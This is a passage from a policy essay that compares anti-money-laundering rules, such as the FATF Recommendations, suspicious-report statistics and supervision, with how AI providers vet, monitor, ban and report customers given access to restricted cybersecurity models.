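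The rules are weaker on the clients of security firms. Suppose someone who doesn't work for a hospital hires an accredited firm to test the hospital's network. The firm's staff would use the model themselves, as the rules require, but they would be breaking into the network for an extortionist. Anthropic asks applicants how a managed service runs, who operates the model and what the customer receives. It also asks for a security contact and the name of the company officer who signs off. Anthropic permits only authorized testing, but the information it lists for applications doesn't include how the firm checks that its clients own the systems it will test.

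Under the FATF's approach, Anthropic would have to assess the firm's procedure for checking its clients, but would not have to check every client itself. Adding one question to the form would partly meet this requirement. If the firm had many new clients abroad, Anthropic could also ask to see the authorization for a few recent tests, much as a correspondent bank asks about particular payments.

Anthropic goes beyond the FATF's rules for correspondents with some other platforms. Customers of third-party platforms built on Claude can get Defense or Red Team Access, but they must follow a link from the platform and apply to Anthropic themselves, so Anthropic knows its customer's customer directly. This would be unworkable for a bank with 100 million people behind its accounts, but it is feasible when only a small share of a platform's users do security work.

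### Cloud platforms

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company they already use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. When AWS added Anthropic's first Mythos model to Bedrock in April 2026, only organizations on an initial allow-list could use it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

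Anthropic now lets cloud customers apply to its verification program directly. They create an Anthropic account, link it to their account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and complete a setup step to prove they administer the cloud account. The cloud company sells the service, but Anthropic decides who gets the looser safeguards. The main condition for a payable-through account is that somebody has checked the people with direct access. Anthropic's process meets this condition without relying on the cloud company's checks.

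Monitoring is harder to arrange. By default, Anthropic's program requires that a person be able to review requests flagged by its automated safety systems, and Bedrock does not yet support this. For now, the program is available on Bedrock only to organizations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention. This favors customers whose requests Anthropic has agreed not to keep, which makes sense only if Anthropic grants exemptions to organizations it already has strong reasons to trust.

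Cloud customers have resisted letting model developers see their data. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic applied a new data retention policy to organizations that had previously used Claude with no retention, including those that reached it through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value lay in being a neutral place between companies and model developers (InfoQ, 2026). Regulated businesses would also have to amend their contracts and their records of who processes their data. The FATF acknowledges that privacy laws may similarly make it harder for banks to review a respondent.

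For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the cloud company can do the review itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to these models for up to 30 days, that its staff may review what the filters flag, and that it does not share the content with the models' developers. Some developers require such a review by Amazon as a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The verification program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, which may be why Anthropic still counts human review as unsupported on Bedrock.

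In banking terms, AWS's review looks like outsourced monitoring, which is acceptable only if the company outsourcing it keeps control of the work. A developer that never saw the flagged content would struggle to judge how good the reviewers were, and might not notice that a customer suspended on one cloud was doing the same thing on another. AWS could solve much of this by reporting its conclusions with enough detail to identify the customer, without sharing ordinary traffic.

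Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the retained data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will also be able to choose fully automated review, and will have equivalent controls whether they buy from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Once the scheme is available, eligible Bedrock customers can apply to the verification program. The scheme should satisfy many of the privacy complaints, but Synapse is a reason to be careful about where the records are kept. If a customer could delete the logs or withdraw access, Anthropic could lose the evidence when it needed it.

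### Resellers that hide their customers

An unauthorized reseller opens an account and lets other people use it without telling the provider. For example, Anthropic accused a shell company of reselling access for MiniMax.

A written ban on resale, like OpenAI's, gives the provider grounds to close a reseller's account. But the FATF also expects a correspondent to look for nested banks that a respondent has not disclosed, and an AI provider would likewise have to look for undisclosed resale for its ban to have much effect. One sign might be that a firm approved for 20 testers is active around the clock in a dozen languages.

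The provider needn't treat every reseller it discovers as a criminal. A consultancy that shares its login with a client may have misunderstood the rules, and could apply for approval as a managed service. But a reseller that cannot say who its users are should lose access, because extra questions are pointless if nobody there can answer them. A shell bank cannot have a correspondent account for much the same reason.

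### When nobody supervises the intermediary

The FATF doesn't require a correspondent bank to check its respondent's customers, partly because the respondent has a legal duty to check them and a supervisor that inspects its work. Most AI intermediaries have no such duty or supervisor. A hospital or bank that builds a tool on Claude has regulators, but they don't examine whether it lets the wrong people use an exploit-writing model.

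An AI provider therefore cannot strictly meet the FATF's conditions for reliance, however good the intermediary's checks are. It can still use the other two arrangements, but it needs a substitute for the missing supervisor. It could check end users itself, as Anthropic does for users of third-party platforms. It could limit the product so that end users' identity matters less, as both companies do with constrained tools. Or it could inspect the intermediary.

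Inspection is the most expensive of these. If a provider had 200 approved partners and spent 40 hours a year reviewing each one's client checks, the work would take 8,000 hours, or about four full-time employees. A large AI company could afford that, but a small one could not. A risk-based approach would reduce the cost, because a partner whose customers press a button on a scanner needs much less attention than one that takes instructions from anonymous clients.

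The same security firms are likely to apply to more than one AI provider, so providers could share one inspection of each firm, just as correspondent banks share a questionnaire. The inspection report would be worth much more than the firm's own answers only if it came from an independent auditor.

Supervision would also be only a limited guarantee. Evolve had federal and state supervisors, and in 2023 examiners identified its weak control over its partners, but the bank still could not work out its users' balances when Synapse's dashboard went down. An AI provider with a supervised partner would still need to test whether it could get a user's identity from that partner, and to do so before the need was urgent.

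## Monitoring and reporting after a customer is accepted

Checks at the start of a relationship show a bank what a customer claims to be, but the bank has to monitor the account to learn whether the claim is true. Three FATF Recommendations set out how the bank must handle the information it gathers. Recommendation 11 covers record-keeping, Recommendation 20 covers reports of suspicious transactions, and Recommendation 21 covers the confidentiality of those reports and legal protection for the people who make them.

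### One alert, from the bank to the authorities

The florist in the earlier example told its bank to expect €20,000 a month and then received €400,000 from a company abroad. The bank recorded the expected figure when it opened the account. If its software raises an alert whenever a month's receipts exceed five times that figure, this payment triggers one, because it is 20 times the expected amount. According to the accounting firm PwC (2019), such systems produce a list of alerts, each tied to transactions or patterns that show red flags.

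An analyst then dismisses the alert, keeps watching the account or escalates the case for further investigation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists the analyst's evidence: the rule that caused the alert, the surrounding payments, the customer's file, the bank's policies and any earlier cases. The florist may have sold its premises, or it may be lending its account to a launderer. A contract of sale would help the analyst decide which, but a €400,000 invoice for flowers from a company founded last month would not.

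Torres and colleagues built a system in which a language model recommends one of the three outcomes and must cite evidence for each claim. They also changed one fact at a time to see whether the recommendation changed sensibly. If they deleted the foreign sender from the florist's case and the model still cited it, the model's stated reasons could not be trusted. On synthetic data, the system's F1 score for escalation was 0.62 out of 1. F1 combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of serious cases found.

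Recommendation 20 requires the bank to report promptly to the country's financial intelligence unit if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the money comes from crime or is linked to terrorist financing. There is no minimum amount. The duty also covers attempted transactions, so the bank must report the transfer even if it refuses to carry it out.

Under Recommendation 21, the law must protect a bank and its staff from liability for breaking confidentiality if they report suspicions in good faith, even if they did not know what the crime was or no crime took place. The same Recommendation forbids them from "tipping off", or revealing that a report is being filed. A guilty customer who heard about the report could move the money or destroy records. In 2017 the FATF clarified how this ban applies to sharing information inside a financial group, so that a bank can still warn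 its own subsidiaries.

Recommendation 11 requires the bank to keep transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct each transaction as evidence. The bank must also keep the customer's file for at least five years after the relationship ends. An investigator who first hears of the florist three years from now should still be able to trace the €400,000.

According to the American Bankers Association, a bank that files a report typically "hears nothing more", so it is hard for the bank to learn which of its alerts were worth pursuing. The criminal investigation arm of the American tax agency (IRS-CI) started a program in March 2025 to give banks more feedback, according to the IRS (2026).

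### How many alerts are false

Compliance staff often say that 95% of alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post for a software vendor, gives a range of 90–95% and credits it to PwC. This is weak evidence for a figure as precise as 95%, because it is a consulting firm's range repeated by a vendor.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, which surveyed 19 large American banks, provides firmer evidence. It reports that in 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, the American name for suspicious transaction reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, so if each report came from a single alert, 96% of alerts led to no report. The share would be somewhat lower if analysts often combined several alerts in one report. The institute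 represents banks and wants the rules changed, but its figures suggest that the popular number is about right for large American banks.

The number measures alerts that led to no report, which is different from alerts about innocent people, because an analyst can wrongly dismiss a launderer and a bank can report someone who did nothing wrong. One would also expect even good software to produce a high share of false alarms when launderers are rare.

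The same survey casts some doubt on the risk ratings behind enhanced due diligence. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers "high risk". A median of roughly 6% were the subject of a report, and investigators followed up on 0.3%. Sanctions screening was even less productive, with a median of one true match in 2.5 million.

### What investigators do with the reports

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The number of useful reports depends heavily on how usefulness is defined.

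At the surveyed banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports. This figure understates how often reports are used, because investigators can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites another GAO finding, that law enforcement opened about 5.4% of reports through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023. That figure covers only the automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which require no suspicion.

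IRS-CI searched the database in 94% of its cases in 2025. Of the investigations it opened, 88.6% had at least one filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. FinCEN links suspicious activity or cash reports to 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organized-crime drug program but only 15.1% in international terrorism. Those links do not show whether the reports gave the FBI new information.

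Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues from these figures that the system fails. The title is unfair in one respect, because it compares every report filed in the country with the investigations of a single agency. The 275 is also an estimate, based on Anthony's assumption that IRS-CI opened 2,631 investigations, the average of earlier years. On that assumption, about 308 would have begun with some kind of filing, 275 of them with a suspicious activity report.

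Anthony's main argument, which doesn't depend on the count, is that if most reports help only after investigators have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for the bank's records, and banks would not need to report millions of people in advance. The objection is serious because Recommendation 11 already requires banks to keep those records. The best answer is that an investigator needs to know which bank to ask, and a search of the database may reveal an account investigators didn't know about. But that is a stronger reason to have a way to locate accounts than to have banks file 4.8 million reports a year.

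The American government's own evidence that reporting is useful is limited. About 90% of the database users who answered FinCEN's survey were satisfied on most questions, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the value of the results. GAO (2024) found that the government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, which makes it hard to know whether its efforts against financial crime work.

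### Where the 1% figure comes from

Critics also often cite the claim that authorities recover only about 1% of criminal money. It has at least two origins.

The older study, UNODC's from 2011, concluded that authorities were seizing and freezing "much less than one per cent" of illicit flows worldwide, according to UN News (2011). OCCRP's *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP* gives the figure as approximately 0.2%.

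The European figures come from Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). Europol asked national asset recovery offices what they had seized and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. It estimated that authorities provisionally seized or froze €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscated €1.2 billion. It then divided both amounts by €110 billion, an outside estimate of what illicit markets in the EU generated each year, to get 2.2% and 1.1%.

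Both numbers in this fraction rest on weak data. Only 15 offices supplied figures for confiscated assets. For seizures, Europol averaged the responding countries' figures as a share of GDP and assumed that the same ratio held across the EU. Confiscation usually comes three to six years after seizure, so the two amounts in any year concern different cases. Money that authorities returned to victims before trial also doesn't count as confiscated.

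The denominator, the estimate of criminal proceeds, matters even more. That estimate of €110 billion was about 0.9% of the EU's GDP, whereas UNODC put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of GDP worldwide. If the worldwide share applied to the EU, Europol's 1.1% would fall below 0.3%. Europol warned that many estimates of criminal proceeds are "mythical numbers", a phrase it took from the economist Peter Reuter.

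In 2020 the European Commission repeated the figure without the warning, stating that authorities froze about 2% of criminal proceeds and confiscated 1%, according to Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime*. A later Europol exercise again put captured proceeds below 2%, according to *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023).

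Ronald Pol's estimate is the harshest. According to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. In the abstract of *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive.

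Authorities seem to recover a very small share of criminal money, probably no more than a few percent. Whether the estimate is 0.1%, 1% or 2% depends mostly on guesses about how much criminal money there is.

### What seizures leave out

Defenders of the system reply that seizures were never its only purpose. Suppose criminals would launder €10 billion a year if nobody checked, and authorities seize 1% of whatever is laundered. If the checks make half of this laundering too difficult or expensive, seizures fall from €100 million to €50 million and the recovery rate stays at 1%. The benefit is the €5 billion that is no longer laundered, which seizure statistics don't record.

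The logic is sound, but the recovery rate would also be 1% if the checks deterred nobody. Crime statistics don't show whether the checks deter crime either. The Florence School of Banking and Finance points out that a better system may raise recorded crime because it detects more violations.

Officials don't agree on what the anti-money laundering system is for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers and prosecutors across the EU about its goal. Their answers included reducing crime, confiscating assets, fighting tax evasion and complying with the FATF's Recommendations, which a country could do fully without preventing any crime.

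One American program shows that quick action can recover much more when a victim notices the crime. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks foreign financial intelligence units to stop stolen money, for instance after a fraudster tricks a company into paying a false invoice. In the 2025 fiscal year, people and businesses reported thefts of $362.6 million to the program. Its partners froze half of that money, and $95.5 million went back to victims. Those cases start with a known theft and payment, so they are weak evidence of how well routine monitoring works, since it has to find crimes that nobody has reported.

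### Watching an approved AI customer

AI providers also monitor their customers, and can use automated classifiers to block a dangerous request before the model answers it. This gives them an advantage over banks, which often examine a payment only after the money has moved.

Classifiers produce false alarms too. Anthropic warns members of its Cyber Verification Program that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. These false alarms interrupt an approved tester's work, whereas a false alarm at a bank takes up an analyst's time and usually goes unnoticed by the customer.

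Reviewing flags by hand would take a lot of people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and its classifiers flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would face 3.65 million flags a year. The 19 American banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance, or about one person for every 1,140 alerts. At that rate, the AI provider would need around 3,200 staff. The real number would be smaller, because many of the bank employees did other work, but the estimate helps show why human review is more practical in the restricted tiers than across a whole service.

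The restricted tiers also offer the best chance of building a record of normal behavior. On its developer platform, Anthropic requires customers to enable the program in a dedicated workspace rather than the default one, and advises them to keep each tier separate. Suppose a hospital group's testing team has Red Team Access and describes its work as testing the group's own network. If the workspace's requests start to involve a water company's control software, each one may look acceptable, since the tier permits exploit development, and a reviewer would see that they are unusual only by comparing them with the team's application. The reviewer could then ask for the authorization to test that software, just as a bank asks the florist for a contract.

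This comparison is harder to automate than the florist's, which uses turnover figures. A tester can leave the target's name out of a prompt, and honest teams change projects often. A provider could still watch for simpler signs, such as a new country, unusual hours or a sudden increase in volume.

This monitoring depends on records, so Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled in the program, except that organizations already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program for internal work with no data kept. Classifiers can still act on a request as it arrives, but if a provider keeps nothing, nobody can later check whether 50 harmless-looking requests added up to an attack. A bank cannot exempt a trusted customer from the record-keeping requirements of FATF Recommendation 11.

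Banks also keep their records much longer. AWS holds traffic to Fable models for up to 30 days, so a hospital that discovered a break-in after three months would be too late to check it. A provider could keep flagged exchanges and the logs of its highest tiers for longer, and delete ordinary traffic quickly. That would be better than keeping every conversation for five years, which would create an enormous archive of private questions that thieves would want to steal.

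### Refusals, bans and secrecy

A bank must hide that it has reported a customer, but when a model refuses a request, the user can tell that something in it set off the provider's safeguards. Someone with bad intentions can then rephrase the request and try again, using each refusal to work out where the limit is.

A bank can refuse a payment openly, but it must conceal any suspicious transaction report from the customer. An AI provider could likewise refuse a request openly without disclosing any later review of the account. Hiding the refusal, for example by deliberately giving a worse answer, would mislead honest users and could be dangerous if a defender relied on the answer.

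When Anthropic bans part of a network of false accounts, the operator learns which accounts Anthropic recognized and can change the rest. But leaving an account open to gather evidence means continuing to serve someone the provider already distrusts. A provider could reduce that risk by applying stricter safeguards to the account while it investigates.

Anthropic also publishes some of what it finds, including the names of companies it accuses of copying its models. A bank could not do this with a suspicious transaction report. Publication lets other companies learn about a method and outsiders examine the accusations. However, a provider can hardly publish the names and payment details of people whom no court has convicted, and another provider would need those details to recognize the same person.

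### What a bank has and an AI provider lacks

| | Banks | AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| **A record of normal behavior** | Expected activity, recorded at the start and compared with the account | A description of the work in restricted tiers, with no published routine for comparing it with use |
| **A legal duty to report suspicion** | Yes, under national laws that carry out Recommendation 20 | None under the FATF's standards |
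| **An agency to receive reports** | The financial intelligence unit | Financial intelligence units deal with suspected criminal money, not dangerous prompts |
| **Lawful sharing between competitors** | In the United States, a specific legal permission for registered institutions | Outside that permission |

A provider can fix the first of these by itself, but the others require government action. A duty to report serious incidents would fill only part of the gap, because an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, while a suspicious transaction report identifies a customer before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

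A general duty to report suspicious users would probably lead to too many reports, as it has in banking, if providers could be penalized for staying silent but not for over-reporting. A narrower duty, covering only signs of planned mass harm or serious attacks by customers in restricted tiers, would produce far fewer reports. It would also need legal protection like that in FATF Recommendation 21, because a provider that reports a reasonable suspicion to the police may otherwise worry that the customer will sue.

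Whoever received the reports would need contacts abroad and staff who could tell a real exploit from an exercise. A person planning an attack can use a model from another country as easily as a local one, so a purely national agency would miss a lot. FinCEN, for comparison, belongs to the Egmont Group, a network of 182 financial intelligence units, and answered 1,115 requests from foreign units in the 2025 fiscal year.

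### When a banned customer moves to a competitor

A customer banned by one AI provider can apply to another the same day. Banks face the same problem, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial institutions share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. The florist's bank could ask a suspicious customer's bank what it knows.

Institutions are allowed to share information, but they do not do so routinely. More than 7,200 had registered by the 2025 fiscal year, but only about 1,690 mentioned the provision in a suspicious activity report. The provision appeared in about 65,480 reports, or 1.4% of the total. Some useful exchanges surely never appear in a report, but judging by these figures, competitors share little when sharing is voluntary.

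AI companies evidently exchange some information, since Anthropic knew that others had seen the same activity in some of the February 2026 copying campaigns. Passing on a customer's identity is legally harder than spotting a common pattern, because privacy law may restrict it. The antitrust concern that Egan and Heim raised about cloud companies also applies to model providers. A law modelled on section 314(b) could list the permitted purposes, such as preventing cyberattacks, and protect companies that share information in good faith.

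Section 314(a) of the same Act may be a more useful model for the most serious cases. It lets law enforcement ask thousands of institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold an account for someone linked by credible evidence to terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal year 2025, 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 positive responses. An equivalent for AI would let investigators find a suspect's accounts at every participating provider without requiring those providers to report everyone who worried them.

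Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a provider wrongly bans someone and four competitors automatically copy the ban, that person loses access to five services, and a successful appeal to the first provider may not restore access to the other four. A provider that receives a competitor's warning should therefore check the customer afresh and make its own decision.

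## Who writes the rules and who inspects

If a bank dismisses its alerts too readily, a government inspector may eventually discover this by reading its files. AI providers write most of their own rules about customers, and no public inspector routinely checks how well the providers follow those rules.

### The chain behind a bank's checks

The FATF sets the standard in its 40 Recommendations. Each government assesses how criminals launder money in its country and passes laws that reflect those risks and the Recommendations. Under Recommendations 26 and 27, it must license or register financial institutions and give supervisors the power to inspect them, demand records and impose penalties. Each bank assesses its own risks and checks its customers accordingly. Experts from other countries evaluate the whole system, including the supervisors.

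Suppose a country's risk assessment finds that criminals often pass money through small shops. A supervisor visiting the florist's bank might pick 50 shop accounts and ask why analysts dismissed the alerts on them. If the analysts never asked for a contract or an invoice, the supervisor could order the bank to review the accounts again. The foreign evaluators would want to know how the supervisor chooses which banks to visit and whether banks improve afterwards, but they would not normally look into the florist's case.

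American regulators want to connect these levels more closely. FinCEN and three other agencies proposed in April 2026 that banks build FinCEN's national priorities into their own risk assessments, and the Federal Reserve followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Under the Federal Reserve's proposal, its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and worry less about "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. That should discourage paperwork that banks do only to please inspectors. A version for AI would have to treat even one wrongly approved customer as a significant failure if the model can write exploits, because that customer could do a lot of damage with it.

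### Laws on paper and results in practice

According to an FATF handout, each evaluation produces two sets of ratings. For each of the 40 Recommendations, evaluators rate whether the country has the necessary laws, powers and procedures, on a scale from non-compliant to compliant. They also rate 11 outcomes from low to high effectiveness, and the country must demonstrate its results. A country with a strict law on company ownership and a register full of invented names could do well on the first set and badly on the second.

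The FATF (2022) reviewed evaluations of 120 jurisdictions and found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But only 10% had effective supervision, and 97% were rated low or moderate on how well private firms prevented money laundering and terrorist financing. On company ownership, 52% had adequate laws, but only 9% were substantially effective.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Where it could, the FATF updated its ratings of laws to include improvements that countries made after their evaluations, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. A country that did badly in 2015, passed a good law in 2018 and enforced it well from then on could therefore have a good rating for its laws and a poor one for effectiveness. The 97% figure also combines banks with estate agents, lawyers and accountants. Large multinational banks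 generally understood their risks and had better controls, while small institutions and the non-financial professions struggled. Even so, supervision would have to have improved a lot since the evaluations to raise the 10% figure to a respectable level.

### What the new round shows

The FATF adopted the first two reports of its new round of evaluations in October 2025. Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February 2026, and on Canada and Türkiye in June. The new round gives more weight to results and rates banks separately from the non-financial professions. It should take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds. Countries receive a list of actions to complete within three years.

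The FATF's (2026) evaluation of the United States, based on a visit in March, shows why the separate ratings are useful. *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the evaluation found a mature and highly capable system with weaknesses in corporate transparency and in the regulation of non-financial professionals. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the country rated high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Supervision of the core financial sector was a strength, but supervision outside it rated low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties.

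The other low rating was for company ownership, where the United States also rated low in 2016. The evaluators estimated that about 11,667 foreign companies a year would report their owners under the narrowed American rules. The original rules would have covered 32 million companies. The evaluators found that the government had not shown this reduction to be proportionate to the risks, and asked it to remove the exemption for US persons.

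FinCEN has since moved in the opposite direction. In August, five months after the evaluators' visit, it made the exemption for American companies permanent. It has also asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of reports from companies that are now exempt. American companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption. The public comment period on the request closed on 30 November, the day before the FATF published its evaluation.

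The FATF has put the United States in "enhanced follow-up", which requires more intensive progress reporting and is separate from the grey list. The country is far from the main numerical thresholds for a referral. It has poor ratings on ten Recommendations, against a threshold of 15, and fell short on two outcomes, against a threshold of nine. The US Treasury announced the result under a headline about the FATF recognizing the system's effectiveness. Peer evaluation can expose a powerful country's weakest point, but it apparently cannot make that country change its policies.

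The distinction between written rules and their enforcement also applies to AI providers, whose published criteria are comparable to a country's laws. Anthropic's requirement that testers get permission in advance, for example, would rate well as a written rule, but only an inspection of actual cases could show whether its reviewers turn away firms that haven't done so.

### Who fills these places for AI access

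| Place in the chain | Banks | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard for customer checks** | The FATF's Recommendations | Mostly each provider's own criteria |
| **Assessment of the risks** | National risk assessments | Government institutes and outside evaluators test what models can do |
| **Decision on a customer** | The bank | The provider, with the US government taking part in one Anthropic tier |
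| **Inspection** | A supervisor examines the bank's customer checks | The EU can evaluate models |
| **Evaluation of countries** | The FATF and its regional bodies | No counterpart |

Governments have put most of their effort into testing models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with developers. These tests can show which models would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but checking whether a provider keeps them out of those hands would require someone to examine its decisions about applicants.

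The US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access, though Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree. Bank supervisors, by contrast, leave decisions about individual customers to the bank and inspect a selection of them afterwards. The government takes part in a small number of Anthropic's decisions before access is granted and, as far as the published rules show, inspects none of the others.

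It makes sense for officials to help approve customers who want to test power grids or interbank transfer networks, because they may know that an applicant is under investigation, or that it runs the system it wants to test. But an agency that helped approve a customer would find it awkward to investigate that approval later, so a different agency should do the inspecting.

The arrangement may also put off foreign applicants. A European grid operator has to explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and it may not want the US government to read an answer that could reveal which of its systems it considers vulnerable.

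### The American intervention of June 2026

The most forceful public decision about access to AI models so far did not concern any particular customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, describes two steps the US government took within ten days.

In early June, the White House published an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers can voluntarily let the government preview certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. The threshold for coverage is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given model qualifies.

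On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive. It told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. The government was concerned about a perceived flaw that might let adversaries bypass the models' safeguards, but Anthropic disagreed with the government about the flaw. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because cutting off only foreign nationals would have been difficult.

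A bank given a similar order could at least have started by searching its files, since it has to identify every customer. An AI provider that has only an email address and a payment card for most users cannot readily tell a French citizen in Texas from an American. The directive in effect assumed a level of identification that AI providers had mostly reserved for their restricted tiers. Recording every user's nationality in case of another such order would be a large intrusion for a rare event, but a provider could reasonably record it for the few thousand people with the most dangerous tools.

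The block also affected institutions that had done nothing wrong. *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority began to question whether existing rules were adequate for autonomous AI systems and growing cyber risks. Bank supervisors therefore have reason to worry about access to AI models, but they supervise the banks that use the models, not the companies that supply them.

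The general suspension did not last. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to businesses by August and Fable 5.1 to anyone by September. Its current list of what Cyber Verification Program applicants must prepare includes no citizenship requirement. But as RUSI points out, the directive showed that the government can require what companies otherwise offer voluntarily, and foreign customers have to plan for the possibility that it will do so again.

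### Rules about models and rules about customers

Neither American measure sets out how a provider should check a customer. The executive order concerns the government's own access to new models. The directive excluded people by nationality, so it treated a vetted British hospital the same as a criminal in Britain and did not cover a criminal with American citizenship.

The EU's AI Act also regulates models more than access to them. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate those models and appoint independent experts to help. Neither article sets rules for how a developer should identify its customers or which ones it should refuse. The AI Office might well ask about customer checks when it examines how a developer controls risk, but those articles contain no equivalent of Recommendation 10 for judging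 the answer.

A duty to screen customers would look more like Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies. A similar law for model providers would also have to define which models it covered. A test of what a model can do would be more relevant for that purpose than Egan and Heim's computing-power threshold, but the regulator would have to repeat the test whenever a provider changed the safeguards.

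### Public criteria or the provider's judgment

RUSI argues for public criteria. It accepts that there are good reasons to grade access, such as vetting experts before giving them models with fewer guardrails. Its complaint is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what people can do if they are denied access. Common criteria would let a testing firm know in advance what evidence it needed, and two similar firms could expect similar answers from different providers. An independent appeal would also help customers whom providers now refuse without giving a reason.

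RUSI also argues that a shared standard would protect providers. Each provider now negotiates with the government alone. A company that wants public contracts, or that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as happened to Anthropic, will find it hard to refuse a request for special access. If every provider followed the same published rules, a company could cite them when an official asked for more than they allowed. The rules could not have overridden the June directive, but they would have made it easier to see how far the government was departing from normal practice.

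Providers also set their own terms, such as Anthropic's right to withdraw access at its sole discretion. There is a practical case for letting them do so. A provider can see misuse as it happens and knows what its models can do, often before any official does. It can also change its rules quickly. Anthropic revised its cyber program in October 2026 and will tighten it again in December, whereas the FATF gave countries more than five years to prepare for its new payment rules. A rule written for today's models would probably be useless after that long.

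A published standard can also be too vague to apply. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but according to RUSI the Code doesn't define the term. Providers and evaluators therefore still have to argue about what it means.

Hurel and colleagues offer a more specific model, but it is designed for the outside evaluators who test AI systems, not for customers. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they distinguish six types of access, from sending prompts to inspecting a model's internal workings, and rate each against seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen credentials. They then assign each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project and AI companies took part in the workshops, so the work is not an independent view of what companies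 owe outsiders. But it shows that competitors could agree on common terms for access without having identical models. A version for customers would need categories for misuse by the customer's own clients and for hidden owners, which matter much less when the user is a known testing organization.

The speed argument is strongest for technical decisions, such as which tasks a new model should refuse and when to cut off a suspicious account. It is much weaker for rules on whether to ask who owns a company, how long to keep records, or whether a rejected applicant can get a human review. Those rules would not need to change with every model, so a public body could set them and leave the technical decisions to providers. That body would also need the power to read providers' files because, by the FATF's figures, enforcing rules has been harder than writing them.

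## How enforcement judges a program in hindsight

Regulators often start reading a bank's files closely because a criminal has used the bank. They know what the customer went on to do, which the staff who approved the customer did not. A launderer's success doesn't by itself put the bank in breach. The usual legal question is whether the bank's program, meaning its whole system of checks, was adequate.

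In the United States, a bank's program must include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and customer due diligence. FinCEN can fine a bank that willfully fails to maintain one. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank, "willfully" in civil cases includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so FinCEN doesn't have to show that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

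The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies broader principles. In its *Final Notice* (2025) on the app-based bank Monzo, it applied the principle that a firm must take reasonable care to organize its affairs, with adequate risk management systems. In its *Final Notice* (2025) on Barclays, it applied a principle requiring due skill, care and diligence.

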